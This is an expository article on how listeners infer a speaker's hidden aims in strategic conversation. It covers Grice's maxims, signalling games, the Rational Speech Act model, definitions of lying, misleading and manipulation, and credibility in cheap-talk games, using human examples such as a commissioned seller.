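# Inferring a Speaker's Hidden Intention in Strategic Conversation

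## Meaning and inference in cooperative conversation

In strategic conversation, the speaker and the listener want at least some different outcomes. Examples include bargaining, cross-examination and much of shopping. The listener has to work out both what the words reveal about the world and what the speaker hopes to gain by saying them. Pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how people convey more than their words literally mean, has a well-developed account of how listeners reason about speakers. Since the late 1980s, linguists and philosophers have recast much of this account in game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people decide.

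Suppose a customer asks a seller which of two products to buy, and the seller recommends product A. The customer doesn't know whether the seller earns a commission on A. The recommendation is good evidence that A suits the customer if there is no commission, but if there is one, the seller might have recommended A whatever its merits. The customer therefore can't infer the product's merits and the seller's aim separately, because how strongly the recommendation supports A depends on why the seller made it.

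The easiest case to understand is the one without the conflict, where the seller only wants to help. Most models of the harder case are modified versions of this one.

### Grice's maxims and implicature

The philosopher H. P. Grice set out the classic account in lectures at Harvard in 1967. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, treated talk as a variety of rational, purposive behaviour, comparable to mending a car or baking a cake with somebody. People who talk together usually recognise some common purpose, or at least a direction, and each expects the others to contribute what that purpose calls for at that point. Grice named this expectation the cooperative principle. Under it fall four groups of more specific rules, the maxims:

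- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, which includes avoiding obscurity and ambiguity, being brief and being orderly.

The maxims matter more as premises for the listener's reasoning than as rules of good conduct. In Grice's best-known example, a driver says, "I am out of petrol," and a passer-by answers, "There is a garage round the corner." The passer-by has not said that the garage is open or has petrol to sell, but the answer would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut. The driver has no reason to think that the passer-by is ignoring the maxim of Relation, and so concludes that the passer-by believes the garage is, or at least may be, open. The passer-by can foresee this reasoning and does nothing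 to block it. An implicature is what a speaker conveys in this way, beyond the literal meaning of the words.

A speaker can withdraw an implicature without self-contradiction. The passer-by could cancel the implicature by adding "but I don't know whether it is open". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* points out, nobody can cancel a logical consequence of a sentence in this way. Implicatures are therefore conclusions about a speaker, which the listener reaches by asking why someone would say that to them in that situation.

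When the seller in the shop says "I'd go for A", the literal meaning is that the seller prefers A. The customer can also infer that A suits the customer's needs, but this implicature depends on the assumption that the seller is answering the question in the spirit in which the customer asked it. Grice did not think cooperation requires people to share ultimate goals. Two people may share the immediate aim of getting a car mended although each plans to drive off in it and leave the other stranded. He also conceded that he had framed the maxims as if talk served only to exchange information efficiently, and that the scheme would have to be broadened to cover influencing what other people do, which includes selling.

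Grice's theory works best when the listener can tell that the speaker isn't following a maxim. A speaker may opt out openly ("my lips are sealed"), or may flout a maxim so blatantly that the listener looks for a further meaning. A teacher whose reference for a philosophy job praises only the candidate's English and regular attendance implicates that the candidate is bad at philosophy. But a speaker may also violate a maxim quietly, and Grice says little about this case beyond noting that such a speaker will sometimes be liable to mislead. A seller who hides a commission violates a maxim in this way. The customer interprets the seller's words as usual, notices nothing odd, and draws a conclusion that those words don't justify.

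### Games, signals and equilibrium

Grice's account also leaves open how strongly a listener should believe an implicature. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (2016), object that such an informal theory predicts only the direction of an effect, while experimenters collect graded judgements. Game theory supplies the missing quantities but requires some terminology.

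In a game, players choose among actions and receive payoffs, numbers that express how much each player values each outcome. A player's type consists of the private facts about that player, such as knowledge or aims, that the other player must guess. A strategy specifies what a player will do in every situation that could arise. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could raise their own expected payoff by changing only their own strategy. The expected payoff is the average payoff across all possible states of the world, weighted by their probabilities.

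The philosopher David Lewis used these notions in 1969 to explain how signals could come to have meaning. He argued that linguistic conventions solve a coordination problem, which, as Schwarz notes in *RSA vs IBR*, is easy to see in a simple signalling game. In one such game, a lookout is on a hill and a driver is below. Either the coast road or the mountain road is blocked, with equal probability, and only the lookout can see which. The lookout raises a red or blue flag, neither of which has any prior meaning, and the driver then picks a road. Both get a payoff of 1 if the driver takes the open road and 0 otherwise.

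The lookout's strategy $S$ maps each state $t$ to a signal, and the driver's strategy $R$ maps each signal to an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Optimality-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to Implicature* gives the expected payoff of such a pair as

$$EU(S,R)=\sum_{t} P(t)\times U\big(t,\,S(t),\,R(S(t))\big),$$

where $P(t)$ is the probability of the state and $U$ the payoff. Suppose the lookout raises red when the coast road is blocked and blue when the mountain road is, and the driver takes the mountain road on red and the coast road on blue. The driver always gets through, the expected payoff is 1, and neither of them could do better. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, because a different signal goes with each state. The same pattern with the colours swapped is an equilibrium too, so the meaning of red is a matter of convention.

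There are also equilibria in which the flags are useless. In one, the lookout raises red in both states, and the driver ignores the flag and always takes the coast road. The driver gets stuck half the time, so the expected payoff is only 1/2. Yet the lookout gains nothing by switching to a more informative plan, since the driver ignores the flag, and the driver gains nothing by watching the flag, since it never varies. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which different states, or different types of speaker, produce the same message, so the message does not distinguish them. For the lookout and driver, pooling is a failure to coordinate, and both would do better with informative signals. Where interests differ, one side may prefer pooling.

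What the driver learns from a flag follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

$$P(\text{state}\mid\text{message})=\frac{P(\text{message}\mid\text{state})\times P(\text{state})}{P(\text{message})}.$$

The driver multiplies the prior probability of each state by the chance that the lookout would send the observed signal in that state, then rescales the products so that they sum to 1. Each road starts with a probability of 1/2 of being blocked. If the lookout always raises red when the coast road is blocked, and raises it half the time when the mountain road is, the products are 1/2 and 1/4. A red flag then makes it 2/3 probable that the coast road is blocked. A message carries information only to the extent that the speaker would have been less likely to send it in a different state. Under pooling, the lookout is equally likely to raise red in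 either state, so the probability stays at 1/2.

In Lewis's game, the driver does not know which road is blocked but does know what the lookout wants, because their payoffs are identical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these identical payoffs as the formal counterpart of Grice's cooperative principle. In the shop, the seller's type includes both what the seller knows about the products and whether the seller earns a commission. Lewis's game can represent only the seller's knowledge.

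### The Rational Speech Act model

Words, unlike the flags, already have meanings. Some game theorists account for this by allowing speakers to send only true messages. Others use literal meanings as the starting point for a chain of reasoning. The most influential model of this kind is the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. In this probabilistic model, speaker and listener reason about each other for a small number of steps. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) describes the model's three layers.

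At the bottom is a literal listener, $L_0$, who takes each utterance at face value:

$$L_0(s\mid u)\propto P(s)\times[\![u]\!](s).$$

Here $s$ is a state of the world, $u$ is an utterance, and $[\![u]\!](s)$ equals 1 if $u$ is true in $s$ and 0 if it is false. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", and dividing by the total gives probabilities. The literal listener rules out the states in which the utterance would be false. The model does not require such listeners to exist. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, describes the literal listener as a dummy component that ties the reasoning to the meanings of words.

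Above the literal listener stands a speaker, $S_1$, who knows the true state and picks an utterance by imagining its effect on $L_0$:

$$S_1(u\mid s)\propto\exp\big(\alpha\times U(u;s)\big),\qquad U(u;s)=\log L_0(s\mid u)-C(u).$$

The utility $U$ of an utterance serves as the speaker's payoff. It increases with the literal listener's confidence in the true state after hearing the utterance, and decreases with the cost $C$, which measures how long or awkward the utterance is. The exponential rule is the softmax function, which turns utilities into choice probabilities, so the speaker usually picks the better utterance but not always. As the rationality parameter $\alpha$ grows, the speaker comes closer to always choosing the best one. When $\alpha$ is 1 and costs are zero, the exponential undoes the logarithm, and the speaker picks each utterance in proportion to the probability the literal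 listener would assign to the true state after hearing it.

At the top is the pragmatic listener, $L_1$, who asks why the speaker chose this utterance over the alternatives. The rule is Bayes' rule again, with the speaker model in the place where the lookout's habits stood:

$$L_1(s\mid u)\propto P(s)\times S_1(u\mid s).$$

Scontras and colleagues rearrange the speaker's rule into a product of truth, informativeness and economy, which correspond to Grice's maxims of Quality, Quantity and Manner. After hearing a false utterance, the literal listener assigns the true state a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the speaker never chooses a false utterance. The maxim of Relation enters once the modeller specifies which question the speaker is trying to answer.

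### "Some" and "all"

The standard test case is the inference from "some" to "not all". If somebody says "Alex ate some of the cookies", most listeners conclude that Alex left a few, although the sentence would still be true if none were left. Grice's explanation is that a speaker who knew that Alex had eaten them all would have said so.

As a numerical example, suppose the listener initially considers two states, "some but not all" and "all", equally likely. The speaker can say "some" or "all", both with zero cost, and $\alpha$ is 1. "Some" is true in both states, so the literal listener who hears it gives each a probability of 1/2. "All" is true only in the "all" state, so the literal listener who hears it gives that state a probability of 1.

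If Alex ate some but not all of the cookies, "some" is the only true utterance, so the speaker says it. If Alex ate them all, both utterances are true. A literal listener would give the true state a probability of 1 after hearing "all" and 1/2 after hearing "some", so the speaker says "some" with probability 1/3. A pragmatic listener who hears "some" multiplies the probability of that utterance in each state by the state's prior of 1/2. This gives 1 × 1/2 = 1/2 for "some but not all" and 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 for "all". Rescaling these values to sum to 1 gives "some but not all" a probability of 3/4.

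| | State: some but not all | State: all |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's belief on hearing "some" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Literal listener's belief on hearing "all" | 0 | 1 |
| Speaker's chance of saying "some" in this state | 1 | 1/3 |
| Pragmatic listener's belief on hearing "some" | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The increase from 1/2 to 3/4 is the size of the implicature. It depends on several things that the older account left out. When $\alpha$ is 2, the speaker says "some" in the "all" state only one time in five, and the listener's confidence in "not all" rises to 5/6. The choice of states also matters. Degen uses the example of a plate of four cookies and treats each possible number eaten as a separate state. "Some" then covers four states, so a literal listener who hears it assigns "all" a probability of only 1/4. A speaker who knows that Alex ate every cookie says "some" one time in five.

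Prior beliefs also affect the result. If Alex is known for overeating and the listener starts out 90 per cent sure that the plate is empty, the same speaker model raises the probability of "not all" only from 1/10 to 1/4, so the listener still thinks the cookies are probably gone. Here the model may give prior beliefs too much weight. Scontras and colleagues report an experiment in which somebody throws fifteen marbles into a pool and an observer remarks that some of them sank. Participants inferred that not all of the marbles had sunk, even though everyone knows that marbles sink. The experimenters' explanation is that an odd remark leads listeners to suspect an odd situation, and so to rely less on their usual beliefs.

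The inference also requires a well-informed speaker. Goodman and Stuhlmuller (2013) considered a speaker who says that some of the apples are red. The listener can conclude that not all are red if the speaker has looked at every apple, but may not be able to if the speaker has looked at only two, because the speaker then doesn't know whether all of them are red. Goodman and Frank report that the model predicted how participants' judgements shifted with what the speaker could see.

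In a more direct test, participants saw sets of geometric shapes and divided 100 dollars in bets among the objects that a speaker's single word might pick out, while others bet on which word a speaker would choose. The model's probabilities correlated strongly with the average bets in both groups. This is good evidence that the model describes how people interpret a helpful speaker, who has nothing to gain from a wrong guess. But people's reasoning does not seem to go very deep. In a later, more complex task, only about 15 per cent of participants showed signs of going beyond the basic steps.

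### Where the model assumes shared goals

The model's assumption of shared goals is in the speaker's utility, in the term $\log L_0(s\mid u)$. Here $s$ is the true state, so the speaker is better off the more firmly the listener believes the truth. Goodman and Frank call what the speaker provides "epistemic help". The two listener rules don't assume shared goals. The literal listener's rule concerns only what words mean, and the pragmatic listener's rule is Bayes' rule, which works for any speaker, provided the listener has the right description of how that speaker chooses what to say.

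Now suppose the speaker is Alex, who wants the rest of the household to believe that there are cookies left, whether or not there are. The utility becomes $\log L_0(\text{not all}\mid u)$, with the state Alex wants them to believe in place of the true one. Saying "all" would convince a literal listener that no cookies are left, so Alex always says "some", even when the plate is empty. The two states pool because Alex says the same thing in both, so a listener who understands Alex's aim and starts with equal priors learns nothing from "some" and stays at 1/2.

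A listener who does not understand Alex's aim applies the standard model and arrives at 3/4. If the plate is empty, the listener has moved away from the truth, although Alex said nothing false and the listener's only mistake was a false premise about Alex. Grice mentioned this kind of quiet violation of Quantity but did not discuss it further.

When a speaker does not aim to inform, the literal meaning can become unreliable as well as the implicature. In the standard model, speakers tell the truth only because they want the listener to believe the true state, and a false sentence would lead the listener to rule it out. Alex does not care whether the listener believes the true state, and would do better with "none" than with "some" if "none" were available. Only a penalty for lying or a risk of exposure could then keep Alex truthful. Cheap talk provides neither, because its messages have no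 direct effect on payoffs, bind no one and cannot be checked.

The framework can still be useful for strategic conversation because the modeller can change the utility, as models of politeness already do. A person who calls a friend's ugly haircut "an interesting look" is balancing informativeness against kindness, and Scontras and colleagues show how to represent this balance as a weighted sum of the two aims. A listener who is unsure of the weights can infer them together with the facts. Goodman and Frank give the general form of such joint inference, with the speaker's type as an extra variable, although in 2016 they still listed the mixing of cooperative and competitive goals among the open questions.

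Even a rough calculation shows how doubt about a speaker's aims weakens a message. Suppose the household thinks Alex is equally likely to be helpful or covering up. In the "all" state, a helpful Alex says "some" one time in three and a concealing Alex says it every time, which averages to 2/3. In the other state, where cookies are left over, both say it every time. On hearing "some", the household should therefore put the probability of leftover cookies at 3/5, between the 3/4 it would assign if it knew Alex was helpful and the 1/2 if it knew he was concealing. The 3/5 depends on the even odds on Alex's honesty, which are assumed.

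## What a hidden intention is

A household that suspects Alex of covering up an empty plate understands "Alex ate some of the cookies" and knows that Alex wants them to believe it, but doesn't know why. Similarly, the customer in the shop has to work out the content of "I'd go for A", including its implicature, and recognize that the seller intends to convey it. That intention is the core of what philosophers call a communicative intention. The customer still doesn't know the seller's further aim in making the recommendation, which might be a satisfied customer or a commission.

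The seller has good reason to make the content and the communicative intention plain, since a customer who misses them won't buy A on the seller's advice. The seller may have an equally good reason to hide the further aim. A hidden intention is a further aim that the speaker does not want the listener to recognise.

### Grice on meaning and openness

In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) argued that to mean something by an utterance, which for him includes gestures and drawings, a speaker must intend to produce a belief in the audience and also intend the audience to recognise that intention. The first intention is not enough on its own. Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief at a murder scene intends the detective to believe that the other man did it, but doesn't mean this by the handkerchief, because the trick works only if the detective fails to recognise the intention behind it.

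That still lets in too much. Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist. He intends her to believe that John is dead and intends her to see that he intends it, but he hasn't told her so, because the head is proof enough. Grice brought out the difference with a pair of cases. In one, a man shows Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X. In the other, he draws the same scene and shows Mr X the drawing. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he had come across it by accident. The drawing tells him nothing unless he takes the man to be informing him of something, and only with the drawing does the man mean that Mr Y has been too familiar. Roughly, then, a speaker means something by an utterance when the speaker intends

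- to produce some effect in an audience, such as a belief;
- that the audience recognise this intention;
- that this recognition be part of the audience's reason for responding as intended.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* explains that later writers call this whole compound a communicative intention. A bare recommendation works like the drawing. When a seller says "I'd go for A", the customer has only the seller's evident intention to advise to go on, so doubts about the seller greatly weaken the recommendation.

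Grice concluded that when a speaker gives a listener information to get him to do something, that aim is not part of what the speaker means. The speaker intends the new belief to be enough to make the listener act, whether or not he recognizes the aim. So the seller's aim of earning a commission is not part of the meaning of "I'd go for A", and it would not be even if the seller openly disclosed the commission.

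A listener's recognition of a speaker's further aim can help that aim succeed or make it fail. Strawson (1964), in *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts*, compared warning with showing off. If you see that I want to put you on your guard, that may itself put you on your guard, so this intention belongs to the act of warning. But if you see that I want to impress you, you may feel disgust instead of admiration. A seller who steers customers towards products that earn a commission similarly risks failing if they recognize that aim.

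### Strawson's arranged evidence

Strawson also found that Grice's three requirements still leave room for concealment. He described his case abstractly, but an example about a leaking roof can illustrate it. A landlord wants his tenant to believe that the roof leaks, so he sets out a bucket and wet towels under a dry patch of ceiling, where she is bound to find them. He knows that she is watching him do it, but she doesn't know that he knows. She realizes that he is staging the evidence and that he wants her to believe in a leak. She also has good reason to think that he wouldn't want her to believe it unless he knew it was true, so she concludes that the roof leaks. He intended her to reason this way.

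The landlord meets all of Grice's requirements. He intends the tenant to believe there is a leak, to recognise that he intends this, and to believe it because she recognises his intention. Yet he hasn't told her anything. As far as she can tell, he doesn't know she is watching, and he doesn't intend her to realise that he wanted her to see through the prop. Strawson therefore added a fourth intention, that the audience should also recognise that the speaker wants them to recognise his aim.

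Strawson didn't claim that four intentions were enough. In a more ingenious case, the speaker might hide something one level further up, which would call for a fifth intention, and so on with no obvious place to stop. Strawson found this "logically embarrassing" and instead described the intentions that make up an act of communication in general terms. They have "essential avowability", meaning that speakers can admit to them without spoiling the act. He therefore excluded insinuation, where the speaker wants the listener only to suspect the intention.

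If Strawson is right, an intention the speaker wants to hide can't be part of what the speaker means, though it may be the only reason for speaking. Strawson's argument rests on the judgement that, in the ordinary sense of the words, the landlord hasn't "told" the tenant about the leak or "communicated" with her. Someone who uses "communicate" more loosely could say that he has. Either way, the landlord's plan works only if the tenant notices one of his intentions and misses another, and a suspicious listener has to distinguish the two.

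### Why a suspicious listener still needs the content

A listener who distrusts a speaker still has reason to work out what the speaker means, as Hasida explains in *Issues in Communication Game*. Suppose somebody tells you that it is raining and you know that it isn't. If you understand the sentence, you still learn that this person wants you to believe it is raining, which is a clue to their hidden intention.

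The liar and the wary listener therefore both want the listener to understand what the liar says. The liar wants this because a lie can't deceive a listener who doesn't understand it, and the listener wants it because the content is evidence about the liar. Hasida models this part of communication as a game in which the sender's type is the content the sender has in mind and the receiver's action is a guess at that content. Both players gain only if the guess is right, so even enemies have the common interest that Lewis's lookout and driver share.

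This holds for most lies and sales pitches, but probably not for all strategic talk. A seller who mumbles through the exclusions in a guarantee wants the customer to miss them, so the two sides' interests conflict even over whether the customer understands what is said.

### Unknown, concealed and deniable aims

Listeners don't know most of the aims behind what they hear, and this usually doesn't matter. If a stranger asks you the time, their aim is unknown to you but not hidden, because they would probably tell you if you asked.

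An aim is concealed when the speaker wants the listener not to recognise it, normally because recognition would make it harder to achieve. An aim can be concealed even if the listener knows about it. For example, a seller may act as if nobody knows about the commission when the customer has already heard about it from a friend who used to work in the shop.

An aim can also be obvious and still deniable, because the listener may be able to prove much less than they believe. Suppose the customer notices that the seller returns to A whenever the talk turns to B, and becomes nearly certain that there is a commission. If the customer says so, the seller can answer "I just think it would suit you", and nothing the seller has said contradicts this. The customer may have good reason to be confident, but the seller's behaviour also has an innocent explanation.

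### Lying, misleading and deceiving

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying is making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it is true. The statement need not be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tells his interrogators that his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes Gris is somewhere else. By chance Gris is there, and the guards arrest him. Ibbieta lied, although his statement was true and he deceived nobody about where Gris was.

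To deceive people is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false, so an attempt that fails is not deception. Deceiving doesn't require a statement, as in Kant's example of packing a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief.

In the narrow sense that matters most for strategic conversation, misleading someone means using words you believe are true to get them to believe something false. In a standard example, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers, "Valentino's been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks." Valentino has been sick, but Mary had a date with him the night before. She isn't lying on the traditional definition, but she is trying to mislead John. If he concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino, she has deceived him.

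Some philosophers would still call her answer a lie, because she believes its implicature is false. Part of what she means, in Grice's sense, is that she hasn't seen Valentino, since she intends John to recognise that she is answering no. She hides only that she knows this is false and why she wants John to believe it. The dispute is about whether someone can lie by implying something, and John is misinformed either way.

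A speaker can also deceive somebody about the speaker's own mind. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a crime boss who secretly suspects that a henchman is a police informant tells him, "There are no informants in my organization." The boss needs the henchman to think that the boss believes this, whether or not the henchman believes it himself. The traditional definition of lying doesn't count this as a lie, so some philosophers have revised it. For a listener trying to work out what a speaker is after, false beliefs about what the speaker thinks can do as much harm as false beliefs about the world.

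Bargaining raises the opposite problem. Two hardened negotiators each say "That is the highest I can go", and each knows that the other routinely misstates such limits. The philosopher Thomas Carson holds that they aren't lying, because neither guarantees the truth of what he says. Roy Sorensen defines lying as asserting what one does not believe, so he counts such statements as bald-faced lies. Neither view implies that either negotiator was deceived.

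The seller may also just keep quiet about the commission. Some philosophers count keeping a person from acquiring a true belief as deception; others reply that ignorance is not the same as error. A customer who has never thought about commissions is ignorant of this one but has no false belief about it. If the customer asks, and the seller laughs the question off so that the customer decides there is no commission, the seller has caused a false belief, and both groups would call that deception.

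### Persuasion and manipulation

Rational persuasion gives the listener reasons and lets the listener weigh them. Manipulation is much harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews rival accounts, most of which do not easily fit ordinary tactics such as guilt trips, exaggeration, nagging and threats to sulk.

The simplest account is that manipulation bypasses reasoning altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. This is too narrow, because the target of a guilt trip is still reasoning. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of, but people generally notice when somebody is nagging them. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators hide their intentions by always projecting different ones. That fits Shakespeare's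 Iago, who poses as Othello's friend while plotting to destroy him, but not a teenager nagging for a new phone, whose intention is obvious. Gregory Whitfield requires only that the manipulator's methods make the intention deniable, but it isn't clear that the teenager's success depends on deniability.

Other philosophers define manipulation by its effect on the target's thinking. Joseph Raz says it perverts the way a person reaches decisions. If every non-rational influence does this, then graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking and dressing up for an interview are both manipulative. Jason Hanna and Massimo Renzo define it as influence that makes people respond less well to their reasons. Their account is hard to judge until they specify whether a person's reasons depend on what is actually good for them or on what they believe is good. Robert Noggle's 1996 trickery account is more definite.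 On this account, manipulators try to make beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them, for example by causing a false belief or a misplaced fear. This covers guilt trips and much of advertising, but it can miss peer pressure and nagging, which may not make any belief, desire or emotion faulty.

Those cases look more like pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who is unconvinced about a drug but takes it because the physician would otherwise be upset. But pressure doesn't account for trickery, and most of the philosophers who discuss pressure say only that some manipulation works this way. Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure covers more cases but doesn't explain why one word applies to both. Noggle has more recently argued that both work by inducing a mistake, since people who give in to pressure act against their own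 better judgement. That may not be true of a parent who buys the phone to get some peace and thinks it was worth it.

Michael Klenk argues that manipulators are negligent because they don't care whether their method reveals any reasons to the target. By that standard, the well-dressed interviewee may again count as a manipulator. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen deny that manipulation has a set of necessary and sufficient conditions, and treat it as a cluster of features that a case can have more or less of. This view accommodates every example but doesn't specify where manipulation begins.

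For strategic conversation, it is enough to describe manipulation as influence that bypasses the listener's informed judgement, usually with its aim concealed. The teenager's case is an exception because the aim is not concealed. A hidden aim also doesn't always make influence manipulative. A seller with a secret commission might show the customer accurate test results for both products, which the customer can check and compare. The seller has a hidden intention but is using rational persuasion.

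It is harder to say whether a sincere advocate is manipulating anyone. A campaigner might honestly believe that a town's water is dangerous and frighten parents with stories of sick children, when in fact the water is safe. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, classes Noggle's account as one that defines manipulation from the influencer's perspective. On such an account, the campaigner isn't manipulating anybody, because the fear seems fitting to the person spreading it. Hanna prefers an objective standard, by which the fear is misplaced whatever the campaigner thinks. The parents can reasonably conclude from the campaigner's sincerity that there is no hidden aim, but that sincerity doesn't make the stories good evidence about the water.

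Goodwill doesn't rule out manipulation either. In the encyclopedia's example, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He means well and the result is good, yet it would arguably have been better to help her without manipulation. Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, separate a speaker's honesty from the speaker's motive, which may be benevolent or maleficent. In their stylised version of *The Wall*, Ibbieta lies twice about where Gris is in order to protect him. He first says Madrid, which keeps Gris safe, and then the cemetery, which gets him killed. Both lies are dishonest, and both are benevolent towards Gris but not towards the interrogators, who are the listeners. A listener who has established that a speaker means well therefore still has to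 work out whom the speaker wants to benefit.

### The speaker's type

In a signalling game, as Hasida sets it out, the sender's payoff can depend on the sender's type $t$, the message $m$ and the action $a$ that the receiver takes. To represent hidden intentions, the type has to contain more than the content meant. It needs three parts, $t=(k,g,w)$: what the speaker knows, the belief or action the speaker seeks, and the weight the speaker gives to the listener's interests. A simple payoff for such a speaker is

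$$U_S(t,m,a)=(1-w)\,G_g(a)+w\,B(k,a).$$

$G_g(a)$ measures how far the listener's response $a$, which may be an action or just a new belief, achieves what the speaker seeks. $B(k,a)$ measures how good that response is for the listener, given the facts. The message doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so this is cheap talk. When $w$ is 1 and $B$ is the listener's own payoff, the two sides want the same thing, as in Lewis's game. A negative $w$ represents malice. For someone like Irving, $B$ must be the speaker's estimate of what is good for the listener, which the listener may not share.

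Suppose that selling A earns the seller a commission worth 1, that getting the right product is worth 1 to the customer, and that the customer will follow the seller's advice. If A is the right product, the seller recommends it. If B is the right product, the seller gets $1-w$ from recommending A and $w$ from recommending B, so the seller recommends A whenever $w$ is below 1/2. Without a commission, the seller recommends the right product for any positive $w$, however small.

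The type has no separate entry for wanting to hide something, because that wish can follow from the payoffs. Suppose the two products are equally likely to suit the customer. A customer who knew that the seller had a commission and a $w$ below 1/2 would realise that the seller recommends A regardless of which product is suitable. The advice would be worthless and the customer might as well toss a coin, so being found out would reduce the seller's chance of selling A from certainty to 1/2. A seller with the same commission and a $w$ above 1/2 would lose nothing if the customer knew both facts, since the advice would still be worth following. But customers can learn about a commission much more easily than about $w$, so a well-meaning seller who expects them to assume the worst may hide the commission too.

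## What words can reveal when talk is free and interests differ

If the customer knows about the commission and knows how much the seller cares about customers, the seller's aims hold no further secrets. The customer still has to decide how much of the sales talk to believe. Game theorists usually start from this case, in which the speaker's bias is known, because the listener can then hold the motive fixed and ask only what the words reveal about the facts. (When the bias is unknown, the speaker also has a reputation to think about.)

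Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that cheap talk affects payoffs because listeners act on it. They are replying to some economists who conclude that it is worthless because it is free, binds no one, and can't be checked by the listener. A lie leads the listener into a mistake, and if the two sides' interests overlap enough, the mistake hurts the speaker too.

### Which claims are credible

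Roughly, a claim is credible if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only when it is true. The blog post *iterated beer response* (2008) gives the example of "I owe you money", which is credible because the speaker doesn't want the listener to believe it if it is false. "You owe me money" isn't credible, because the speaker is happy for the listener to believe it either way.

Farrell and Rabin call a claim self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true. In their main example, Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and a firm called Rayco, which thinks the two equally likely, must give her a demanding job or an undemanding one. If she would be bored in the undemanding job with high ability and overwhelmed in the demanding job with low ability, she wants the same match as Rayco and can simply tell it her ability. But if the demanding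 job pays better and she wants it regardless, Rayco learns nothing when she says her ability is high. Given the example's payoffs, Rayco then gives her the undemanding job because it is the safer choice. This hurts Sally if her ability is high, because she can't say anything that she wouldn't also say if it were low.

A speaker can make some claims that are credible and others that are not in the same conversation. *Relevance in Cooperation and Conflict* (Franke, de Jager and van Rooij, 2009) describes a game in which Alice sees the result of a coin toss and Bob has to guess it. Bob wins if he is right and Alice wins if he is wrong, so he should ignore her when she says "heads". Suppose a judge sometimes tells Alice that it is "share time" instead of tossing the coin. If Bob guesses this correctly, both win, and if he mixes up share time and a coin toss, both lose. Alice is free to lie about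 share time but never gains by it, so Bob can believe her when she announces it and still ignore "heads" and "tails".

These judgements assume that words have their ordinary meanings, although the mathematics doesn't require it. Any code that Sally and Rayco both understood would work, as with the lookout's flags, and there is always a "babbling" equilibrium in which Rayco ignores whatever she says. Farrell and Rabin find this equilibrium absurd when interests match. People who share a language start from the usual meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

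Farrell had turned this attitude into a formal test, which Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) describe in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of cheap-talk experiments. The test considers what would happen if a speaker in a given equilibrium made an unexpected claim of the form "I belong to group X". The listener should believe the claim if being believed would make the members of X, and nobody else, better off than they are in the equilibrium. The equilibrium fails the test if a claim that meets this condition is available.

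One of the survey's games shows where the test runs into trouble. To give it a story, suppose that a builder is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, and a client can offer the full job, a trial or nothing. The builder's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Full job | Nothing | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled builder | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Unskilled builder | 1, 0 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |

Without further information, the client offers a trial. "I am skilled" passes Farrell's test, since a skilled builder would rather have the full job and an unskilled one would rather keep the trial. But once the client believes this claim, a builder who doesn't make it reveals that he is unskilled and gets no work, which leaves him with a payoff of −1. He would rather claim to be skilled and get 1. The claim was therefore credible only as long as the client didn't act on it, and no equilibrium of this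 game passes the test. Yet Blume and colleagues report that when experimenters gave people a game with these incentives, the stronger type kept identifying itself successfully, and this outcome was remarkably stable.

Matthew Rabin proposed a more cautious test in 1990. It requires that truthful speakers get their best possible outcome when the listener believes them, and that the listener would respond the same way even after allowing for possible imitators. "It's share time" meets both conditions. "I am skilled" fails the second, because a client who expects unskilled builders to copy the claim goes back to offering a trial.

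The philosopher Robert Stalnaker brought credibility into pragmatics in a chapter of *Game Theory and Pragmatics* (2006), co-edited by Anton Benz. He counts a claim as credible if only speakers for whom it is true would choose it, assuming the listener will believe it. When Alex says he ate "some" of the cookies, the household can accept the literal claim, because it is true whether or not he emptied the plate. The implied claim, "some but not all", is not credible, because Alex wants them to believe it even if he ate them all.

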